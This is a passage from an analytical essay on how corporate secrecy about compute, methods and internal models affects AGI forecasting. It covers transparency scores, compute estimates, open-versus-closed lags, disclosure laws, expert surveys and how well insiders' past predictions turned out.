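That drop exaggerates the change, because 55 of the items were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several others harder. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

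The items that matter most to a forecaster are among those the leading companies disclose least. The table gives the share of available points that seven of the companies earned:

| Company | Compute | How it acquired its data | Basic facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Google | 11% | 33% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 22% | 33% | 75% |
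| DeepSeek | 44% | 17% | 75% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google's 11% for compute is one point out of nine. Nine companies earned at least one point in this category, and nine named the provider of their computers, so Google and xAI must have earned their single point by naming theirs. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs took. The last column covers details such as a model's size, its design and any other models it derives from.

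By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a forecaster can't judge how much of a rise in scores reflects greater ability.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may regard compute as a competitive advantage. IBM received full marks, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, though IBM probably had less to protect. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs.

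Companies have also published documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Omissions harm forecasting more than delays do, because a forecaster can wait three weeks for a document.

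### Whether outsiders can still estimate compute

An analyst who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate its training compute with simple arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is the figure in Epoch AI's table of models and about a twentieth of the one in the "secret sauce" study by Mertens and colleagues.

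Outsiders usually lack both inputs for closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Epoch AI's table has no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. Secrecy may not explain every blank, since the table also lacks figures for some open models from that year, such as Kimi K2.6. It does give figures for two closed models from 2025, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, but Epoch AI labels both figures speculative. If both are right, xAI used almost eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI's methods may have been much less efficient, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong.

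Informal guesses exist for 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, mentions a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and attributes it to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This estimate is useful as a rough order of magnitude but too uncertain for measuring how efficient either company's methods are.

Such estimates can also be circular. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. An analyst who infers compute from scores will mistake the effect of a secret method for extra compute.

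Secrecy can distort even simple counts of AI models. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate. If companies disclose less, the count could level off while the number of large models keeps growing.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute more accurately than the compute used in a single training run, because chips, data centres and spending leave more traces. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* compares the compute of five leading companies and reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Stock market listings have also forced some disclosure. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, their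 listing documents revealed what they spent on compute for research and development.

But a company's total compute is a poor guide to how much went into any one model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. So a forecaster can follow C(t) for a whole company but often can't tell whether a better closed model came from more compute or from better methods.

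### Ideas that researchers no longer discuss

Published research used to fill part of this gap. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). It also said, in passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), that DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing.

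A fixed six-month delay would do forecasters little harm. If methods improve 3x a year, a forecaster who relied on DeepMind's papers would underestimate its efficiency by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but would still get the growth rate right. Papers that DeepMind never publishes are a bigger problem. One current researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today. That is one person's view of a hypothetical case, but the Transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gain since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their experiments.

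In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, how to train models to learn as reliably as people do, and from as few examples. Sutskever declined to explain, saying he had many opinions but "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He thought it was probably possible, because people do it.

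This is close to the ability that many forecasters think current models lack. Sutskever's answer is good evidence that he has an idea but weak evidence that it works, because the founder of a company that has raised $3 billion might say the same about an idea he had barely tested.

Sutskever also argued that a researcher can demonstrate a new idea with fairly little compute. AlexNet was trained on two chips, no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, and he suggested that the reasoning work behind o1 was not especially compute-heavy. If so, counting chips gives little warning of a discovery. Patel pointed out that the Transformer caught on only after it had kept working at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. A company may therefore need little compute to find an idea but much more to learn how valuable it is.

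Safe Superintelligence is hard for forecasters to assess. Sutskever said it might go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first, though he had come to see more value in gradual release. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little is known about the company beyond its funding. Its methods will not appear in public data until it releases a model.

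### The reasoning model, from rumour to recipe

OpenAI's reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best-documented case of a company withholding a major insight. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough towards AGI. Its source said the model could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, but Reuters could not verify this. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was continuing under the name Strawberry.

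OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said in the announcement that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the details of the algorithm. One chart plotted accuracy against training compute on an axis without numbers. The company hid the model's raw chains of reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

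DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how it trained the model. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded an ordinary language model only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but says it hadn't fully caught up.

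| Date | What outsiders learned | Months since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A project with an unverified ability in mathematics | 0 |
| July 2024 | The project's new name and its focus on reasoning | 8 |
| September 2024 | The abilities of o1-preview and the general principle | 10 |
| January 2025 | A published method that works | 14 |

Someone who believed the first report had ten months' warning of the model. But the report contained little that a forecaster could use. It described no method, and a model's ability to solve school mathematics would not have suggested that time horizons were about to start growing faster. METR did not confirm the faster trend until January 2026, 26 months after the first report.

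Fourteen months is also the minimum time the idea went unpublished, because OpenAI must have had some version of it before Reuters heard about it. In the hazard model, if somebody finds an important insight with 5% probability each year and keeps it secret for 14 months, the chance that somebody has an unpublished one today is 1 − 0.95^(14/12), or about 6%. Advances as large as o1's may well be more frequent, and at 20% a year the chance is about 23%.

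### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI measured how quickly others catch up by comparing closed models with open ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

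The gap in scores fits the stricter figure better. Open models were eight points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a little over six months of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year.

Other tests mostly show a longer gap. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suspects developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests.

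Competitors used to take longer to catch up. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper 23 months before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Ben Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread treats OPT-175B as a deliberate attempt to replicate it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

| What open developers matched | Approximate delay |
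|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | More than a year |
| Reasoning models, starting with o1-preview | 4 months, without fully catching up |
| Best closed models of early 2026, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Best closed models of 2026, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

These delays depend on more than secrecy. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet GPT-3 took much longer to match, mainly because of the money and engineering skill required. By 2025 several companies had trained large models, so a hint about the right approach was enough for DeepSeek to come close to o1 within months.

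The delays also start on the day a company releases a model, so a forecaster estimating how long an insight stays exclusive has to add the time before release. For o1, that was at least ten months if the rumours referred to the same work, more than twice the four-month delay after release.

### Matching a result without learning the method

A rival that reaches the same score may have used a different method. Before DeepSeek released R1, many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible solutions, or that OpenAI rewarded each step of its reasoning separately. DeepSeek reports in its paper that it tried both without much success. It got good results from a simpler method, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how closely that method resembled o1's. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which left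 open how many others there were.

Once DeepSeek had published R1, forecasters knew that its reasoning ability did not depend on anything only OpenAI knew. But they couldn't rule out that OpenAI's method would improve more with scale. Two methods can perform about equally well at one level of compute and very differently at another, as the comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM showed.

Followers can also save compute by learning from the leader's model. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model released less than six months later, a score of 148.2. The estimated training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about one eleventh as much. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, may have had better methods than OpenAI used for GPT-5, or it may have trained on text written by stronger models. The GPT-5 estimate is also speculative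 and could be too high. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these explains the difference in compute.

If followers learned the leaders' methods, they should need fewer experiments of their own and could spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI checked this using the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI calls the evidence from these three companies inconclusive.

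### Models that companies keep to themselves

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small because leading companies don't always release their best models. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased and without a score. Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR assessed the company.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. As with its result at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, outsiders could see evidence of an ability before they could use the model. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians didn't have to take OpenAI's word for those results. OpenAI said results without such proofs might contain errors.

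The manuscripts are better evidence than a rumour about school mathematics. But OpenAI selected them, so they don't show how often the model failed. They also don't show how much compute the model used on each problem, what was new in its training or when OpenAI finished training it. Without that date, outsiders can't measure how far the company's internal work is ahead of its products.

We can still estimate how much an internal lead would matter. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, and open models trail the public one by four to six months. The open models are then ten to twelve months behind the internal model. If effective compute grows 12x a year, they are behind by a factor of 8 to 12 in effective compute. Someone who looked only at released models would estimate a factor of 2.3 to 3.5.

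### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

Some companies have begun to publish figures about their internal work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the level of the index could be too high. A constant bias would matter less for the trend. But if Anthropic changes the rating model, or if the models get better at describing their own contributions, the index could rise faster than the real share.

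Even an accurate share would not be enough to work out the speed of research. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and Claude does its 26% instantly. The remaining tasks take 74% of the original total time, so research goes 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a larger effect, with AI assistance making progress 1.9/1.2 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. Both could be right, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for compute to run experiments, automating the rest of the work saves little time.

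The index is therefore a reasonable early sign of the feedback that the AI Futures Model is meant to predict, but a weak sign of whether AGI still needs an undiscovered insight, because Claude could lead most routine experiments even if nobody had found that insight. METR's visit to Anthropic gives forecasters better evidence, despite the redactions, because METR chose its own analyses and had no product to sell.

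### What disclosure laws would tell a forecaster

Two laws now require some disclosure but leave most of the useful facts confidential. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must document its design, training methods, data and compute. Regulators can request these documents, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

A company also has to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters would learn little from these notifications even if they saw them all. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023, and the guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026 is 130 times the threshold.

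California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report when they release such a model, but the report need not give the model's compute or design. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are not meant for the public, but they are the closest either law comes to addressing the gap between internal and public systems.

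Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others. Most of the difference came from disclosures about how people use their models, such as usage policies. These disclosures are of little help in estimating K(t).

Forecasters would benefit from a public record of each frontier model's training compute and the date its training finished. The compute figures would help them separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and the dates would show whether companies are waiting longer to release their models. Companies could publish both without revealing how any secret method works.

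### When silence is evidence

Without such a record, a forecaster may try to learn from what a company stops publishing, as Flyorov did with fission papers in 1942. In the earlier hazard-model calculations, silence meant that nobody had seen a sign of a secret, which made the secret less likely. But a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject has changed its behaviour, which can make a secret more likely.

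Let p be the probability, before the papers stop, that the laboratory has made an important discovery on the subject. Let a be the chance that it would go silent if it had, and b the chance that it would go silent anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

P(discovery given silence) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has made a discovery, and a 90% chance that it would stop publishing if it had. If the chance that it would stop publishing without a discovery is also 10%, then its silence raises the probability of a discovery to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If that chance is 50%, the probability rises only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. If it is 90%, silence is equally likely with or without a discovery, and the probability stays at 10%.

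Leading AI companies are now mostly in the later cases. OpenAI earned no points for disclosing compute or basic facts about its main model, so silence about the next model's design would not be surprising. Google DeepMind's embargo has a similar effect on its research papers. Six months without a "strategic" paper could once have suggested a discovery, but the embargo would produce the same gap even if there were no discovery. General secrecy therefore makes it harder both to learn what a company knows and to notice when it has something new to hide.

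Treating each laboratory's silence as separate evidence of a discovery can exaggerate the evidence. If two laboratories working on the same discovery stopped publishing independently, each with a 50% chance of doing so even if there were no discovery, the probability that the discovery exists would rise from 10% to about 26%. But if both stopped because competition had made every company more cautious, the second laboratory's silence would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near the 17% reached after the first.

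A publication gap on one topic is more informative than a company-wide gap. If a research group that regularly published on continual learning stopped while its colleagues kept publishing on everything else, company policy would be a less likely explanation. The researchers might still have changed jobs or given up on a method that didn't work. Even if forecasters had good reason to suspect that the group was withholding a discovery, they still wouldn't know how important it was or how soon anyone could build AGI with it.

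## Surveys, forecasting panels and insiders' predictions

A forecaster who can't tell what a company is withholding can still ask others when they expect AGI. Thousands of researchers, panels of practised forecasters and the heads of the leading companies have given predictions. The company heads have seen unpublished results, and they mostly expect AGI sooner than the others do. This may be because they are better informed or because they have a commercial interest in predicting it early. Forecasts that have already come due provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

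### What the surveys asked, and when

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey with medians of 2047 and 2116, surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 as the new date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

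| Year of survey | Date of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

New wording probably doesn't explain the change, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If AGI fails to arrive and forecasters learn nothing else, their median date should move later each year, as it does for the outsider in the hazard model. The respondents' median date instead moved earlier three times in a row, so progress seems to have kept surprising them. If they had expected the next year's news to move their date earlier, they should already have moved it. Three moves are a small sample, though, and the respondents were not all the same people each time.

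The forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for automating every task. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

The long delay before publication matters more for AI than for most subjects. Researchers answered the survey three months after OpenAI released o1-preview and a month before DeepSeek published a working recipe for a reasoning model. If effective compute grew 12x a year, it grew nearly 80-fold in the 21 months before their answers were published. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought when reasoning models were new.

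Company secrecy also affects who receives the survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. In 2023 most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, so unwillingness to answer may be a fairly small problem. But according to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, who have the most access to unpublished work, because those companies now publish less in the places it draws names from.

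The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panel directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each questionnaire. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both groups gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

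*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system and asks when most panellists will agree that one exists, so those dates don't refer to when a company first has AGI. A company could use AGI internally for a year without affecting the answer. That year matters much more to someone who expects AGI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2050. The post's main text requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote sets a harder test, requiring it to beat the top human performance.

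Asking about the panel's future opinion can cause confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question that the Institute had reported as the probability of rapid AI progress. Panellists had in fact estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their answer should be

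0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.5

per cent, more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. The Institute corrected its description but said that the problem didn't affect its main findings.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026 it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. The second question requires a system that can also assemble a model car, while the Institute's requires no physical work. The Institute sets a higher bar in other ways, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 18 years.

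The choice of respondents probably explains part of the difference between forecasts. People who forecast AI in their spare time are likely to expect a lot from it. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, close to the Metaculus date. Respondents to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave 2040 in the early 2010s, before most of the advances that later surveys reflect, and respondents to AI Impacts' first survey gave 2061 a few years later.

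Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Fifty-four thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 20 thought current methods were enough, and most of the others thought current methods might be enough.

Twenty-three respondents said AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five. At least 19 of these 68 people must also have said that AGI takes a breakthrough. Even odds of a breakthrough within five years imply a hazard rate of about 13% a year, well above the 5% used in the earlier example. The poll is too small to be conclusive, and its definition of AGI is easier to meet than the Institute's, but it suggests that many researchers who believe an insight is missing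 expect somebody to find it soon.

### Forecasts that have come due

People make forecasts about AI far more often than they score them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that everyone calls progress fast, but few say how fast or whether people expected it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions on AI, climate, weapons and disease. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known.

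Four of those concern AI benchmarks or contests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
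| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but this may have been because they were more optimistic about the technology than the superforecasters, rather than because they had inside knowledge. They were also more optimistic on two climate questions, where it made them less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

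Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of all forecasts also did no better than the formula, although it was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple formulas. But the AI results are also consistent with forecasters expecting a steep trend to flatten.

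The Institute's current panel may be making the same mistake. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

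There are 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year. With METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would grow to

1.5 × 2^(255/207) ≈ 3.5 hours,

almost exactly what the panel said. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow to about 6.4 hours. METR had published evidence for the faster rate in January. Whether or not any panellist did this calculation, the median forecast matches the slower of two public trends.

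Their longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, whereas even the slower trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. A slowdown in compute could justify some caution, but the one Whitfill and colleagues modelled begins only around 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

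### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 points out of 42 and meeting the cut-off for a gold medal. The model worked within the time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had three former medallists grade them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, graded by the olympiad's own markers.

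OpenAI said that the model was not GPT-5, which it was about to release, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. It attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during answering, but did not publish the details of the method. Outsiders could read the proofs but not test the model.

MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competition problems, tried the leading public models on the same olympiad. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. An outsider who had tested every publicly available model that week would have badly underestimated what the companies could already do.

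This secrecy can explain only a little of the miss in the 2022 tournament. OpenAI described its techniques as new in 2025, so in 2022 they were probably still undiscovered and there was nothing to withhold. The forecasters' mistake was to think researchers were unlikely to find them so soon. Some of the later evidence was public. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems together had scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days, but the announcement still gave forecasters good reason to put the chance of gold in 2025 much higher than 2.3%.

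The other three AI questions roughly show how the forecasters did when secrecy mattered less. Companies reached those scores with publicly available models, though they often didn't publish how they had trained them. Superforecasters had given the three outcomes an average probability of 12%, and experts 30%. Both groups therefore underestimated progress that anyone could observe, even if unpublished methods explain all of the difference between these probabilities and the lower ones for the olympiad.

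Withholding the olympiad model kept outsiders behind for months, but the tournament's forecasters were wrong by years. Most of their error therefore seems to have come from caution about public trends. The effects of caution and secrecy cannot be separated exactly, because the trends depended on ideas that companies had kept secret for a time.

Google DeepMind's announcement also weakens the idea that OpenAI had a decisive secret, because the two companies' different models reached the same score on the same problems. Either the companies found similar methods independently, or different methods were good enough.

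Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people at a frontier laboratory usually know what is coming months before everyone else, but that this result was so recent that it surprised many of his colleagues too.

### Insiders, former insiders and outsiders

Company leaders and ordinary researchers both gave their expectations around the start of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. By January its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful capabilities within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had shortened his estimate from about ten years to between three and five. AI Impacts' survey respondents, who also answered in December, gave 2042.

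Part of this gap comes from definitions, since AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones. Private information may explain some of the rest. But the o3 results were public, and the leaders of three rival companies changed their tone within a few months of one another, which is easier to explain by news they had all seen than by private information at each company.

| Person | Position | When | What they said |
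|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | January 2025 | Powerful capabilities in two to three years |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | October 2025 | Superintelligence may be less than ten years away |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | About 60% by the end of 2028 that an AI builds its successor with no human involvement |
| Andrej Karpathy | Left OpenAI in 2024 | October 2025 | AGI is about ten years away |
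| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist and critic of language models | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is not AGI |

Clark's forecast is the easiest to score because he gave probabilities. He also put the chance at about 30% by 2027. If he meant the end of that year, and it hasn't happened by then, his figures imply a chance of (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 43%, that it will happen during 2028. Pachocki and Karpathy spoke in the same month and disagreed less than their positions might suggest, although Pachocki was talking about a more advanced system.

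The deadlines for a few insider predictions have passed, with mixed results. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80%. Amodei was right about the direction, but his prediction was probably too early, even for his own company.

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved human help. Because OpenAI directed the work, defined the milestone and judged the result, this is weak evidence that its leaders can predict anything outside their control. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder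 test.

### What private access is worth

Insiders have the clearest advantage when forecasting the next few months. For example, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the Institute's survey opened. Anyone who knew the result could have told the panel that its forecast for December was already nearly out of date. Knowing the result would have helped much less in choosing between 2035 and 2050 as a date for AGI, because it would not have shown which abilities were still missing.

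Employees also know little about their company's rivals. In the earlier example with four laboratories, an employee's forecast differed substantially from an outsider's only if the employee's own laboratory had made the discovery. In that model, a sudden change in employees' forecasts at one company should worry an outsider more than steady optimism at all of them.

Insiders' steady optimism could come entirely from who chooses to work at frontier companies. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that they are four times as likely as the rest to join a frontier company. Then 80% of the company's researchers will expect AGI within ten years before any of them has seen a private result. Interviews with insiders add further selection. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, covers a series of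 interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of three companies. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

Companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, since investors pay more for a company that may be close to AGI. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. But companies also have reasons to sound calm. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, said publicly that both were playing down the potential power of their systems. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026),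 he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear elsewhere. If he is right, forecasters who automatically add years to every insider's date may be correcting in the wrong direction.

Former employees no longer have a salary to protect, though some may still own shares. They don't agree with one another either. Karpathy and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in 2024, and their predicted dates for AGI are about eight years apart. They worked on different things and have had different information since then, but a secret that settled the question would presumably have brought their forecasts closer together.

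A fair comparison would put the same dated questions to company staff and outsiders, keep the answers sealed until the private results came out, and check whether staff who changed jobs also changed their forecasts. The 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, which tests knowledge of a field more than access to unpublished results. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it would be hard to apply a good short-term record to AGI.
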